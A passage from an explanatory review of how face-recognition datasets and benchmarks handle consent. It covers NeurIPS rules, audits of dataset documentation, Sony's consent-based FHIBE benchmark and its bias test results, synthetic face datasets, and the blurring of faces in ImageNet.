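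These recommendations protect people partly by having researchers collect more information about them. If leaked, a file that links a face to an age, a country and an ancestry would do more damage than an unnamed face from Flickr. Andrews and colleagues reduce the risk by publishing sensitive facts such as disability or pregnancy only as totals, and by replacing exact locations with a city or country. Some risk remains because researchers need to know which group each person belongs to in order to compare error rates between groups.

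### Which rules are binding?

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, turned some of these ideas into rules when it adopted a code of ethics in April 2023. Under the code, authors who create a dataset of real people should ask for explicit consent "or explain why they were unable to do so". They should not use a dataset that its maker has taken down, except to audit or criticise it. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* gives DukeMTMC-ReID as an example of a dataset that should not appear in submissions.

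This clause is close to a rule that would have stopped Babnik and colleagues from using MS1MV2, but it applies only to papers submitted to NeurIPS and mentions datasets but not pretrained models.

The clause on consent is weak because researchers can explain why they did not get consent instead of getting it. A team that scraped a million faces could write that asking everyone was impractical. The code also requires researchers to follow a university's procedures for research on people, but only when they interact directly with participants, so the requirement does not cover scraping. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, notes that many research ethics guidelines have exemptions similar to the American one for public data, described earlier.

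NeurIPS can reject a paper that breaks the code, but it has mostly used ethics reviews to give advice. NeurIPS (2022) described that year's reviews as a way to inform and educate authors, not to punish them. In 2023, the first year of the code, reviewers flagged 53 main-track papers for failing to comply with it, according to NeurIPS. Some of those papers may not have broken the code, since a flag only raises a concern for others to examine, and reviewers may have missed other violations.

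The rules on documentation became stricter in 2026. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, announced that every dataset submission must include the Responsible AI fields of Croissant as well as the basic ones. NeurIPS's hosting guidelines list eight:

- limitations, including uses the makers advise against
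- known or suspected biases
- personal or sensitive information
- suitable uses, with evidence that the data measures what the makers say it measures
- likely effects on society, good and bad
- whether the dataset contains synthetic data
- the datasets it came from
- how people or software collected, cleaned and labelled it

Authors who leave these out risk rejection. The fourth field requires them to write about construct validity. None of the eight descriptions mentions consent, although the code of ethics still applies. An earlier version of the guidelines listed 20 fields, including the labellers' demographics and a maintenance plan, neither of which has its own field in the final set. The conference's tool checks that a file is valid and sufficiently complete and, where possible, that the data loads, but it cannot check whether a statement about bias is true. Decisions on the first papers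 under these rules were due on 24 September 2026, so there has been little time to study their effect.

International standards are narrower in scope. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning, including ways to measure properties such as accuracy, completeness and representativeness. ISO/IEC 19795-10, from 2024, covers tests of biometric systems across demographic groups and requires the Gini coefficient, as mentioned earlier. Companies follow these standards by choice unless a contract or law requires them to. A laboratory could report error rates as ISO/IEC 19795-10 requires without showing that the people in its test photographs had agreed to be in them.

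### How many datasets meet the standards?

The most useful count comes from *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024), which covers 238 papers from the NeurIPS datasets track: all 158 that introduced datasets in 2021 and 2022, and a random 80 of the 193 from 2023. The datasets span many subjects, including health, banking and biology, so the results are not specific to faces.

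Datasheets accompanied 48% of the papers in 2021, 62% in 2022 and 53% in 2023, or about 130 papers in all. The 2023 figure comes from a sample with a margin of error of about eight points, so the fall from 2022 may be mostly due to chance. The true share could be higher, because the team did not count datasheets that authors had posted on a website. The team checked only whether a datasheet existed, and a datasheet can be thin or evasive.

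The origins of the data were often hard to trace. In 136 papers (57%), the authors built their dataset from material that somebody else had already recorded. Many wrote only that they had "collected" or "downloaded" it, leaving it unclear whether they scraped it and what they discarded. Of 41 papers that relied on crowd workers for labels, 13 did not name the platform, so readers could not look into the working conditions.

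Most of the datasets were still available, but 44 papers used a personal or laboratory website and 32 used Google Drive, neither of which usually keeps a record of versions. For 20 papers, requests for access were checked individually by hand, in some cases because the data was medical or open to misuse. Wu and colleagues could find no licence for 36 papers, although a table in the same review gives 30. Either figure is about one paper in seven, whereas most of the datasets that Chen and colleagues examined had no licence.

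Only 96 papers (40%) discussed ethics. The others did not necessarily neglect a duty, since some of their datasets may not have involved people. When the 96 discussed privacy, they mostly described removing names, faces or number plates, and seldom discussed what contributors had agreed to. The field as a whole probably does worse than the review suggests, because this track has unusually detailed requirements for submissions.

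Interviews by Zhao and colleagues help explain these numbers. Few of the dataset builders they spoke to knew of the existing guidance, much of which, including Hutchinson and colleagues' paper, appeared outside the main machine learning conferences. One person could not remember seeing any explicit guidelines for collecting fair data. The interviewees already cared about the subject, so awareness is probably even lower among other researchers.

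The interviewees also said the field gives little credit for the work. One called data "a second-class citizen in ML research", and another said that no university or company wanted to pay for upkeep year after year. They could not tell who was using their datasets, because a citation may refer to a paper's ideas and not its data. Three members of the interview team had also worked on the Sony AI recommendations, so they had an interest in showing that the obstacles are real. The interview findings still agree with the NeurIPS review, in which documentation was common but far from universal even at a conference that encourages it.

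### Can a document prevent harm?

Gebru and colleagues tested their questions by writing a datasheet for LFW, which they picked largely because its creators had documented it so well. Despite that documentation, the people in its news photographs had no say in how researchers used the pictures. IBM also described in detail how it made Diversity in Faces, but this gave the people pictured no say either. Careful documentation can even make a questionable dataset look responsible. Chmielinski and colleagues list this "ethics-washing" among the ways a future version of their label could fail.

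Gebru and colleagues accept that datasheets are not a complete solution, partly because makers cannot foresee every use of a dataset, but they argue that the questions can change a dataset if its makers read them early enough. Some evidence comes from Google, where teams writing Data Cards noticed problems they wanted to fix, such as a high share of unknown values. But those reports come from the people who designed the cards, and they concern data quality, which makers already have a reason to improve. Hutchinson and colleagues, who also regard documentation as necessary but not sufficient, call for more studies of its costs and benefits. A good study would compare teams that answered the questions before collecting data with teams that answered them afterwards.

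Following the fuller recommendations is expensive. Andrews and colleagues give the example of GeoDE, for which paid contributors took 62,000 photographs of objects at $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total. At that price, ten million images, the size of MS-Celeb-1M, would cost $10.8 million. Photographs of people would cost more, because someone has to obtain consent and handle withdrawals. A test set is much cheaper. At the same rate, the 1,270 portraits in Gender Shades would cost about $1,400, and 138,000 images, the size of IJB-C, would cost about $149,000.

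Cost is therefore a much better excuse for scraping a training set than for scraping a benchmark. For training sets, Andrews and colleagues suggest sharing costs through consortia and moving research money away from methods that need huge amounts of data. They also accept that some good practices may not scale, but argue that this is not a sufficient reason to abandon them. That argument is unlikely to satisfy researchers who must compete on accuracy with rivals using millions of scraped faces.

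Dataset makers also have reasons to withhold information. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet may expose a company to legal risk or reveal trade secrets. An author who states that nobody in a dataset consented invites objections that a vaguer author avoids. Reviewers can reduce the advantage of being vague by judging a missing answer more harshly than an unflattering one.

Andrews and colleagues propose something more ambitious, based on a practice at more than 300 scientific journals. A conference would review the plan for a dataset, including how its makers will obtain consent, and accept the paper before the makers collect any data. They would then know that the expense would lead to a publication, and reviewers could object to a plan for scraping while there was still time to change it.

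## Can a face benchmark be built without taking people's photographs unasked?

A reviewer who rejects a plan to scrape faces should be able to suggest something better. This is awkward for a test of bias, which needs photographs of the people for whom face recognition works worst, and they are often the people police and governments most want to watch with it. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem with their own benchmark.

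Their benchmark, CelebSET, has 20 pictures each of 80 celebrities, split equally among darker-skinned men, darker-skinned women, lighter-skinned men and lighter-skinned women. The pictures came from IMDB-WIKI, a collection scraped from IMDb and Wikipedia, in which 81.8% of the images show White people and 7.2% show Black people. To balance the test, the team had to use a much larger share of the Black celebrities' pictures, which exposed that group more. Raji and colleagues put the ratio at two to one, but their own image counts imply about 11 to one.

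Adding a few more pictures of a film star to a dataset does little harm, but ordinary people have more to lose. The paper gives the example of a startup that signed a deal with Zimbabwe's government to collect images of the faces of millions of citizens, partly from CCTV, without asking them.

The team had no way to reach the celebrities to ask for their consent. If the celebrities had been allowed to opt out later, each removal would have changed the benchmark and made later scores harder to compare with earlier ones.

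The audit did produce useful results. Gender Shades and its follow-up had criticised the gender classifiers of Microsoft and Amazon, which now had gaps of only 0.25 and 0.50 percentage points between the best-served and worst-served groups. Clarifai's classifier, which those audits had left out, had a gap of 19.1 points. But when guessing people's ages, Microsoft's and Amazon's products had gaps of about 29 points. The companies seem to have fixed little beyond what auditors had measured, although the groups in CelebSET also differ in age, which may explain part of the gaps in guessing age.

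Raji and colleagues conclude that poor audit results can justify stopping a product, but good results cannot justify using it. The Sony AI team whose recommendations appeared in the last section looked at auditing from the developer's side. A company that wants to check its software for bias can use scraped data and accept the legal risk, or it can skip the check. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* calls skipping the check "ethics nihilism".

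### How Sony recruited people for FHIBE

Sony tried to follow its own advice in building FHIBE, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Most participants sent in pictures of themselves, about six each, and 417 people appear beside someone else. The pictures date from 2011 to 2024, because people could submit old ones.

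Sony recruited participants through companies that supply paid online workers. According to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), participants had to be adults and pass a short English test, since all the forms were in English. Sony also excluded residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions, and four American states, including Illinois. Illinois's biometric law is a likely reason for that state's exclusion, which would mean that a law protecting people's faces also kept them out of a benchmark that asked for consent.

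The invitation had to state the pay, the purpose and the risks, including that strangers might use the pictures for deepfakes or impersonation. Everyone pictured signed a consent form. Sony told the suppliers not to reward participants for recruiting others and not to help anyone through the sign-up, so that nobody would feel rushed into signing.

Participants can withdraw some or all of their data at any time and keep their pay. Sony promises to act within 30 days. It removes the pictures, replaces them with similar ones if it can, publishes a new version and emails every user asking them to delete the old one. Sony knows whom to email because users must register with a name, an organisation and a purpose. Microsoft had no such plan for MS-Celeb-1M. Sony still depends on users to delete the old version, and it tells participants that withdrawing cannot undo research or software others have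 already made with their data.

The suppliers had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median pay for the people pictured was 12 times that rate.

Participants described themselves, as the team had recommended. They gave their age, their pronouns and the regions their ancestors came from, and picked a skin tone from six samples. Sony asked for pronouns rather than gender identity because people usually share pronouns openly, while revealing gender identity can be dangerous in some places. Paid annotators did tasks that benefit from consistency, such as outlining faces and bodies.

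Skin tone was still hard to label consistently. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025) reports that when Sony's own specialists graded 500 pictures, their answers matched the collected skin-tone labels only about half the time, compared with about 95% for facial hairstyle. A researcher who compares two neighbouring skin types in FHIBE is therefore comparing groups that overlap.

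FHIBE's terms of use forbid training AI systems on it, except tools that detect or reduce bias, and forbid trying to identify the participants. They also forbid using it to test products for law enforcement, emotion recognition, and some uses in immigration, education and work. These limits keep participants from unknowingly helping the police. But a police force also cannot use FHIBE to check its own software for bias, although policing is one of the areas where bias does the most damage.

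### Did people send their own pictures?

Sony's suppliers delivered 28,703 photographs, and Sony published just over a third of them. It rejected 6,868 for poor quality or for not meeting the specifications, and 5,855 because of problems with consent or copyright forms. It then removed 3,848 more, from 1,718 people, because of signs that the sender was not the person pictured. For example, some photographs turned up elsewhere on the web, and others showed landmarks that did not match the stated location.

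The team then searched by hand for the pictures of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found 14 of them, or 3.5%, online. It removed those 14 but did not search for the others. If the same rate holds among the 1,600 or so people it did not check, about 55 people in FHIBE have pictures that can be found online. Some may have posted and submitted their own photographs, but others may be in this consent-based dataset without having consented.

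Xiang and colleagues suspect that good intentions made fraud more attractive. Suppliers offered more money for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, and the removed pictures were more likely to show older people. Letting participants send old photographs made the pictures more varied, but it also made theft easier. Photographing everyone in person would have prevented most of this, but the pictures would have been uniform and come from far fewer places.

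The checks also made the dataset expensive. Sony paid its suppliers about $308,500, or $10.75 for each picture delivered, and spent around $450,000 on further checks, legal work and software. The total was about $74 per published picture, excluding the wages of the 25 staff who worked on the project. The suppliers' bill alone came to $30 per published picture. At $30 each, a training set of ten million images would cost $300 million, compared with $10.8 million at the price of photographs of objects.

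### What did the tests on FHIBE find?

Xiang and colleagues ran existing models on eight narrow tasks, such as finding faces, outlining bodies and verifying identity, and then tested two general models that connect images with text.

For face verification they chose three well-known networks: FaceNet, ArcFace and CurricularFace. The table shows how often each one failed to match two pictures of the same person, with the threshold set to accept 0.1% of pairs of different people. The figures are 100% minus the hit rates in the supplement.

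| Group | People | FaceNet | ArcFace | CurricularFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun "she" | 719 | 40% | 13% | 3% |
| Pronoun "he" | 795 | 18% | 2% | 1% |
| Darkest skin type | 412 | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| Lightest skin type | 69 | 40% | 17% | 6% |
| African ancestry | 638 | 17% | 4% | 3% |
| Asian ancestry | 689 | 24% | 8% | 6% |
| European ancestry | 126 | 14% | 7% | 3% |

All three networks missed women more often than men. The team traced much of this to hairstyles, which varied more among the women. Developers might therefore be able to close the gap by teaching a network to cope with changes of hair, instead of the usual remedy of collecting more pictures of women. But the evidence is a correlation, and nobody has yet shown that this works.

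People with the lightest skin had the highest miss rates, contrary to what many readers would expect. But the team set a separate threshold for each group, which Grother and colleagues had warned against. If a network gives strangers in one group higher similarity scores, that group gets a stricter threshold, which reduces its false matches but increases its misses. The table is therefore reasonable evidence of how well each network tells people apart within a group, but not of the errors to expect at a border gate or on a phone.

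Other results help to explain gaps that earlier tests had only measured. Face detectors did slightly better on women than on men, and for one detector, RetinaFace, an important reason was that bald heads are harder to detect. Software that divides a face into parts did worse on older people, mostly because it performed poorly on grey and white beards.

FHIBE and FACET, an earlier scraped benchmark, gave opposite results on which skin tones person detectors handle better, though the differences were only a few points. FHIBE's detailed labels made it possible to check separately the pictures in which most of the body was visible. Detection in those pictures did not differ significantly by skin tone, so the gap in FHIBE probably came from people who were partly hidden.

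The general models showed cruder biases. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to captions, could describe each person as male, female, gender-neutral or "a person". It chose "a person" with a probability of 0.69 for people who use "he" and 0.38 for people who use "she", as if men were the default. BLIP-2, which answers questions about images, sometimes called people thieves or drug dealers when the team asked about their jobs. When asked what crime a person had committed, it gave more toxic answers for people with African or Asian ancestry.

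These tests come close to violating Sony's own terms, which forbid users to infer gender, race and similar traits from the pictures. Xiang and colleagues say they do not condone such questions outside bias detection. An outsider who wanted to repeat Gender Shades with FHIBE, to test whether products guess gender equally well for all skin tones, would probably need Sony to confirm that the same exception applies.

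### Can FHIBE measure rare errors?

A verification test needs many pairs of different people, and the number of pairs depends on the number of people. If each person is compared once with every other person, n people give:

n × (n − 1) / 2

FHIBE's 1,981 people form about 1.96 million pairs. By the looser rule of thumb mentioned earlier, which calls for ten false matches, that is enough to measure an overall FMR of about 1 in 200,000. But measuring bias requires comparing groups, which are much smaller. The 719 women in the verification test form about 258,000 pairs, enough to measure an FMR of about 1 in 26,000. The 69 people with the lightest skin form 2,346 pairs, enough for about 1 in 235.

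These limits are generous, because the same people recur in many pairs. In practice, Xiang and colleagues used at most 3,000 pairs of different people per group, so at an FMR of 0.1%, a group's threshold depends on at most three false matches.

Combining several traits makes the groups smaller still. Sony counts 1,234 combinations of age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine pictures each. Over half the pictures show people aged 18 to 29, and about 4% show people aged 60 or over. FHIBE can reveal large differences between broad groups in how often common errors occur, but it cannot replace NIST's tests at strict thresholds.

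FHIBE's pictures are also easier for models than those scraped from the web. Participants usually stand near the middle of the frame and close to the camera. At the same nominal false match rate, ArcFace matched 87% of the genuine pairs of women in FHIBE and 66% of those in a sample from IMDB-WIKI. Label errors and differences in age may account for some of that gap, but Xiang and colleagues found that models did better on FHIBE in many other tasks too.

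Meta has built face benchmarks with the consent of the people filmed. The first version of its Casual Conversations dataset contains 45,186 videos of 3,011 people in five US cities. The second has 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in seven countries. Participants reported their own age and gender, and annotators judged their skin tone.

| | Casual Conversations 1 | Casual Conversations 2 | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
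| People | 3,011 | 5,567 | 1,981 |
| Share from Africa | 0% | 0% | 44.7% |
| Share from Asia and Oceania | 0% | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| Share from Latin America and the Caribbean | 0% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Share from Europe | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Share from North America | 100% | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| Visual variety (Vendi score) | 28.7 | 41.9 | 69.6 |

The Vendi score estimates how many completely different images would contain as much variety as the dataset. Scraped collections score higher, between 86 and 151. Meta's videos mostly show people indoors, facing the camera, with only their head and shoulders in view. They are better suited to testing a video-call feature than a street camera.

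Sony made this comparison, and it naturally chose measures that matter to its own project. Meta's second Casual Conversations dataset includes more people than FHIBE, so it has about 15.5 million possible pairs of different people, nearly eight times as many. The extra pairs would help measure rare false matches, if Meta's terms allow that use.

### How do developers make synthetic faces?

Synthetic faces might supply the scale that consent makes expensive. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Faces*, reviewed 25 synthetic datasets for face recognition and describe three main ways of making them:

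- In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network draws faces while another tries to tell them from real photographs. The first learns to fool the second.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from photographs in small steps. It can then start from pure noise and arrive at a new face.
- A 3D model starts from scans of real heads. Software combines them into new heads, adds hair, clothes and lighting, and renders pictures from any angle.

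The pictures of each invented person have to vary enough for the network to learn much from them, but not so much that they stop looking like one person. In SynFace, an early GAN dataset, the average similarity score was 0.198 for two pictures of the same person and 0.079 for pictures of different people, and the two groups of scores overlapped heavily. In the more recent MorphFace, the averages were 0.436 and 0.008.

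To compare the datasets, Borsukiewicz and colleagues collected published results for networks of the same type trained on about half a million images. The scores are average accuracy on LFW and four harder benchmarks of real photographs.

| Training set | How it was made | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | Scraped photographs | 94.70% |
| VariFace | Diffusion | 94.11% |
| MorphFace | Diffusion and 3D model | 93.32% |
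| Vec2Face | GAN | 92.00% |
| DigiFace-1M | 3D model | 83.45% |
| SynFace | GAN | 67.89% |

A network trained on the six-million-image version of VariFace reached 95.67% accuracy, beating one trained on CASIA-WebFace. The review overstates this result by presenting it as proof that synthetic data can replace real data. CASIA-WebFace dates from 2014 and has a twelfth as many images. On the three benchmarks for which the review compares more datasets, a network trained on the scraped collection Glint360K had an error rate of 0.86%, against 2.78% for the best synthetic set. VariFace's makers had also not released the dataset, so other researchers could not use it to check the result.

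The comparison also relies on accuracy over a few thousand pairs, which is a poor guide to performance at strict thresholds. Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge this and want future studies to report false match and false non-match rates.

### Does balancing synthetic faces make recognition fairer?

Someone building a dataset of synthetic faces can generate equal numbers for every group without finding people to photograph. In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) tried this by training a small model on about 50,000 templates of real faces, each with an estimated age, race and gender, so that it could produce new templates for any combination of the three. They then used an existing generator, Arc2Face, to turn the new templates into pictures.

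For face recognition the team made about 500,000 images of 10,000 invented people. To judge fairness, they divided each group's miss rate by the overall miss rate:

ratio for group g = FNMR of group g / overall FNMR

A ratio of 1 means the group does no worse than average. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the ratio for the worst-served racial group averaged 1.10 over five benchmarks for the network trained on SynthFaces, and 1.53 for one trained on Vec2Face images. But the SynthFaces network was far less accurate, averaging 76.4% against 93.5%. On LFW it scored 91.3%, below DeepFace's 2014 score.

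The low accuracy also makes the fairness result hard to interpret. The ratio divides the worst group's miss rate by the overall miss rate, and no group can miss more than 100% of its genuine pairs, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the overall miss rate. Suppose a good system misses 5% of pairs overall and 10% in its worst group, while a poor one misses 60% overall and 66% in its worst group. The ratios are 2.0 and 1.1, so the poor system looks much fairer even though it misses more pairs in every group.

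Karpukhin and colleagues also found the smallest gaps in accuracy between groups on a balanced set of real faces, which somewhat supports their approach. But the networks differed in design and training as well as in data. A convincing test would train the same network on balanced and unbalanced synthetic faces until both were about equally accurate.

### Whose faces did the generators learn from?

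Most face generators were trained on photographs of real people. In their review, Borsukiewicz and colleagues name CASIA-WebFace, WebFace4M and FFHQ as the usual sources. The makers of the first two scraped pictures of celebrities without asking them. FFHQ's 70,000 pictures came from Flickr under permissive licences, which Borsukiewicz and colleagues treat as a form of consent. As with MegaFace, the licence came from whoever uploaded the picture, who was often not the person in it.

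A synthetic dataset can therefore be a derivative dataset in the sense used earlier, one step further removed from the original photographs. The benefit is that anyone who downloads it gets invented faces instead of pictures of a real person. But the people whose photographs trained the generator still had no say. If the objection to scraping is that people have a right to refuse to help build face recognition, generating new pictures does not address it.

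DigiFace-1M comes closest to avoiding photographs used without permission. After withdrawing MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft made it from 3D scans of 511 people who had agreed. Its faces look unnatural, and a network trained on it made about three times as many errors as one trained on CASIA-WebFace when the datasets were the same size. Another team later used Arc2Face to make the faces more realistic, which raised average accuracy to 88.13%. But Arc2Face had been trained on WebFace42M, so the improvement depended on scraped photographs. Even Sony's FHIBE relied indirectly on pictures from the web, because Sony painted over bystanders with Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on such pictures.

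Generators may also reproduce the people they learned from. Borsukiewicz and colleagues searched CASIA-WebFace for the real picture most similar to each synthetic face. Most of the closest matches scored below 0.4 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, but several datasets had some much higher scores. Visual comparison suggested possible leaks in Vec2Face, IDiff-Face and IDNet. Vec2Face's developers had found a 0.4% overlap and removed those faces, but another group still argued that their method fails to create new people.

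A similarity score cannot settle whether a generator has leaked a face from its training photographs, because unrelated people also look alike. Some faces in the synthetic dataset GANDiffFace closely matched faces in CASIA-WebFace, although the generator was trained only on FFHQ. The same people may appear in both FFHQ and CASIA-WebFace, or the matches may be coincidences. Either way, software might mistake a synthetic face for the real person it resembles.

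Karpukhin and colleagues report an average distance of 0.74 between each invented template and the nearest real one in their training data, compared with 0.43 for a simple method that blends real templates. A few faces can be near-copies even when the average distance is large, so the smallest distances matter more. The team claims no formal guarantee of privacy, and hardly anyone has studied whether an attacker could recover the original photographs from a synthetic dataset.

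### Can synthetic faces serve as a test?

If synthetic faces can train a recogniser, they might also test one, and the test set would need no photographs of real people. The results so far are poor. SynFace reported 99.98% accuracy on a synthetic copy of LFW, but when other researchers repeated the training, the network scored about 84% to 86% on the real LFW.

ControlFace10k, a synthetic set intended for evaluation, has the opposite fault. A strong recogniser gave pairs of pictures of the same invented person an average similarity score of 0.667, and pairs showing different people 0.624. At the threshold where its false match and false non-match rates were equal, both were 41%, not far from guessing. The recogniser was trained on millions of real faces, so the problem is more likely to be the test, whose supposedly different people look almost the same.

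These failures come from how the correct answers in a synthetic test are set. Two photographs of a real person show the same person, whatever software concludes. For an invented person, the correct answer is whatever the generator's maker intended, and makers often check it with a face recogniser. They also remove invented people who look too much alike. This takes out many of the look-alikes that cause false matches, and the check favours systems that resemble the recogniser used. A system could therefore have a very low false match rate on the test and still confuse real people who look alike, such as cousins.

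Synthetic faces are better suited to finding out why a known error happens. A tester can change the lighting on one face and keep everything else the same, which is nearly impossible with photographs from the street. The tester would then need to check the results on real people.

### Blurring faces in ImageNet

Many image benchmarks do not need faces. Most of the people in the ImageNet competition's pictures, for example, are there by accident. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), ImageNet's team therefore tested the effect of blurring faces. It found faces in about 243,000 pictures, or 17% of the total, and trained standard networks on the blurred and the original versions.

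Blurring the faces lowered overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. The loss was larger for categories of objects that are often near a face, such as harmonicas. Networks trained on the blurred pictures were equally useful as a starting point for other tasks, such as recognising scenes. Neighbouring models on a leaderboard can differ by only one point, so scores on the blurred and original versions should not be ranked together.

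Sony's team had recommended hiding more than the face, and in FHIBE it painted over bystanders entirely. This affected about 10% of the pictures and caused no significant loss of accuracy in the four tasks Sony checked.

Blurring faces cannot help a face recognition benchmark, because the test needs recognizable faces. The table compares blurring with the other two approaches.

| | Photographs with consent | Synthetic faces | Blurred photographs |
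|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Everyone pictured, with a right to withdraw | Usually none from the people the generator learned from | None, but the faces are hidden |
| Coverage | Whoever can be recruited; FHIBE has few older people | Any mix the maker asks for, if the generator can draw it well | Whatever the scraped collection contains |
| Cost | About $74 per published picture for FHIBE, without staff | About 7 cents per picture for one 3D method | Finding and blurring the faces |
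| Use as a test of face recognition | Sound for common errors, too small for rare ones | Weak, because no real person fixes the right answer | None |

Datasets of consented photographs are weak because they are small, and money could make them larger. To see ten false matches at a false match rate of one in a million, a tester needs about ten million pairs of different people, or roughly 4,500 people in each group. NIST's search test uses eight groups, so covering them all would take about 36,000 people. FHIBE's suppliers cost about $156 for each person in the published dataset. At that rate, recruiting 36,000 people would cost around $5.6 million, less than the $6.5 million the US government spent on FERET in the 1990s. The test would need more people than this, though, because each person would appear in many pairs.

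Asking people for their photographs stops being practical when a benchmark has to test the largest searches. A search of 12 million mugshots needs a false match rate of about 1 in 5 billion, and measuring that rate the same way would take over 300,000 people in every group.
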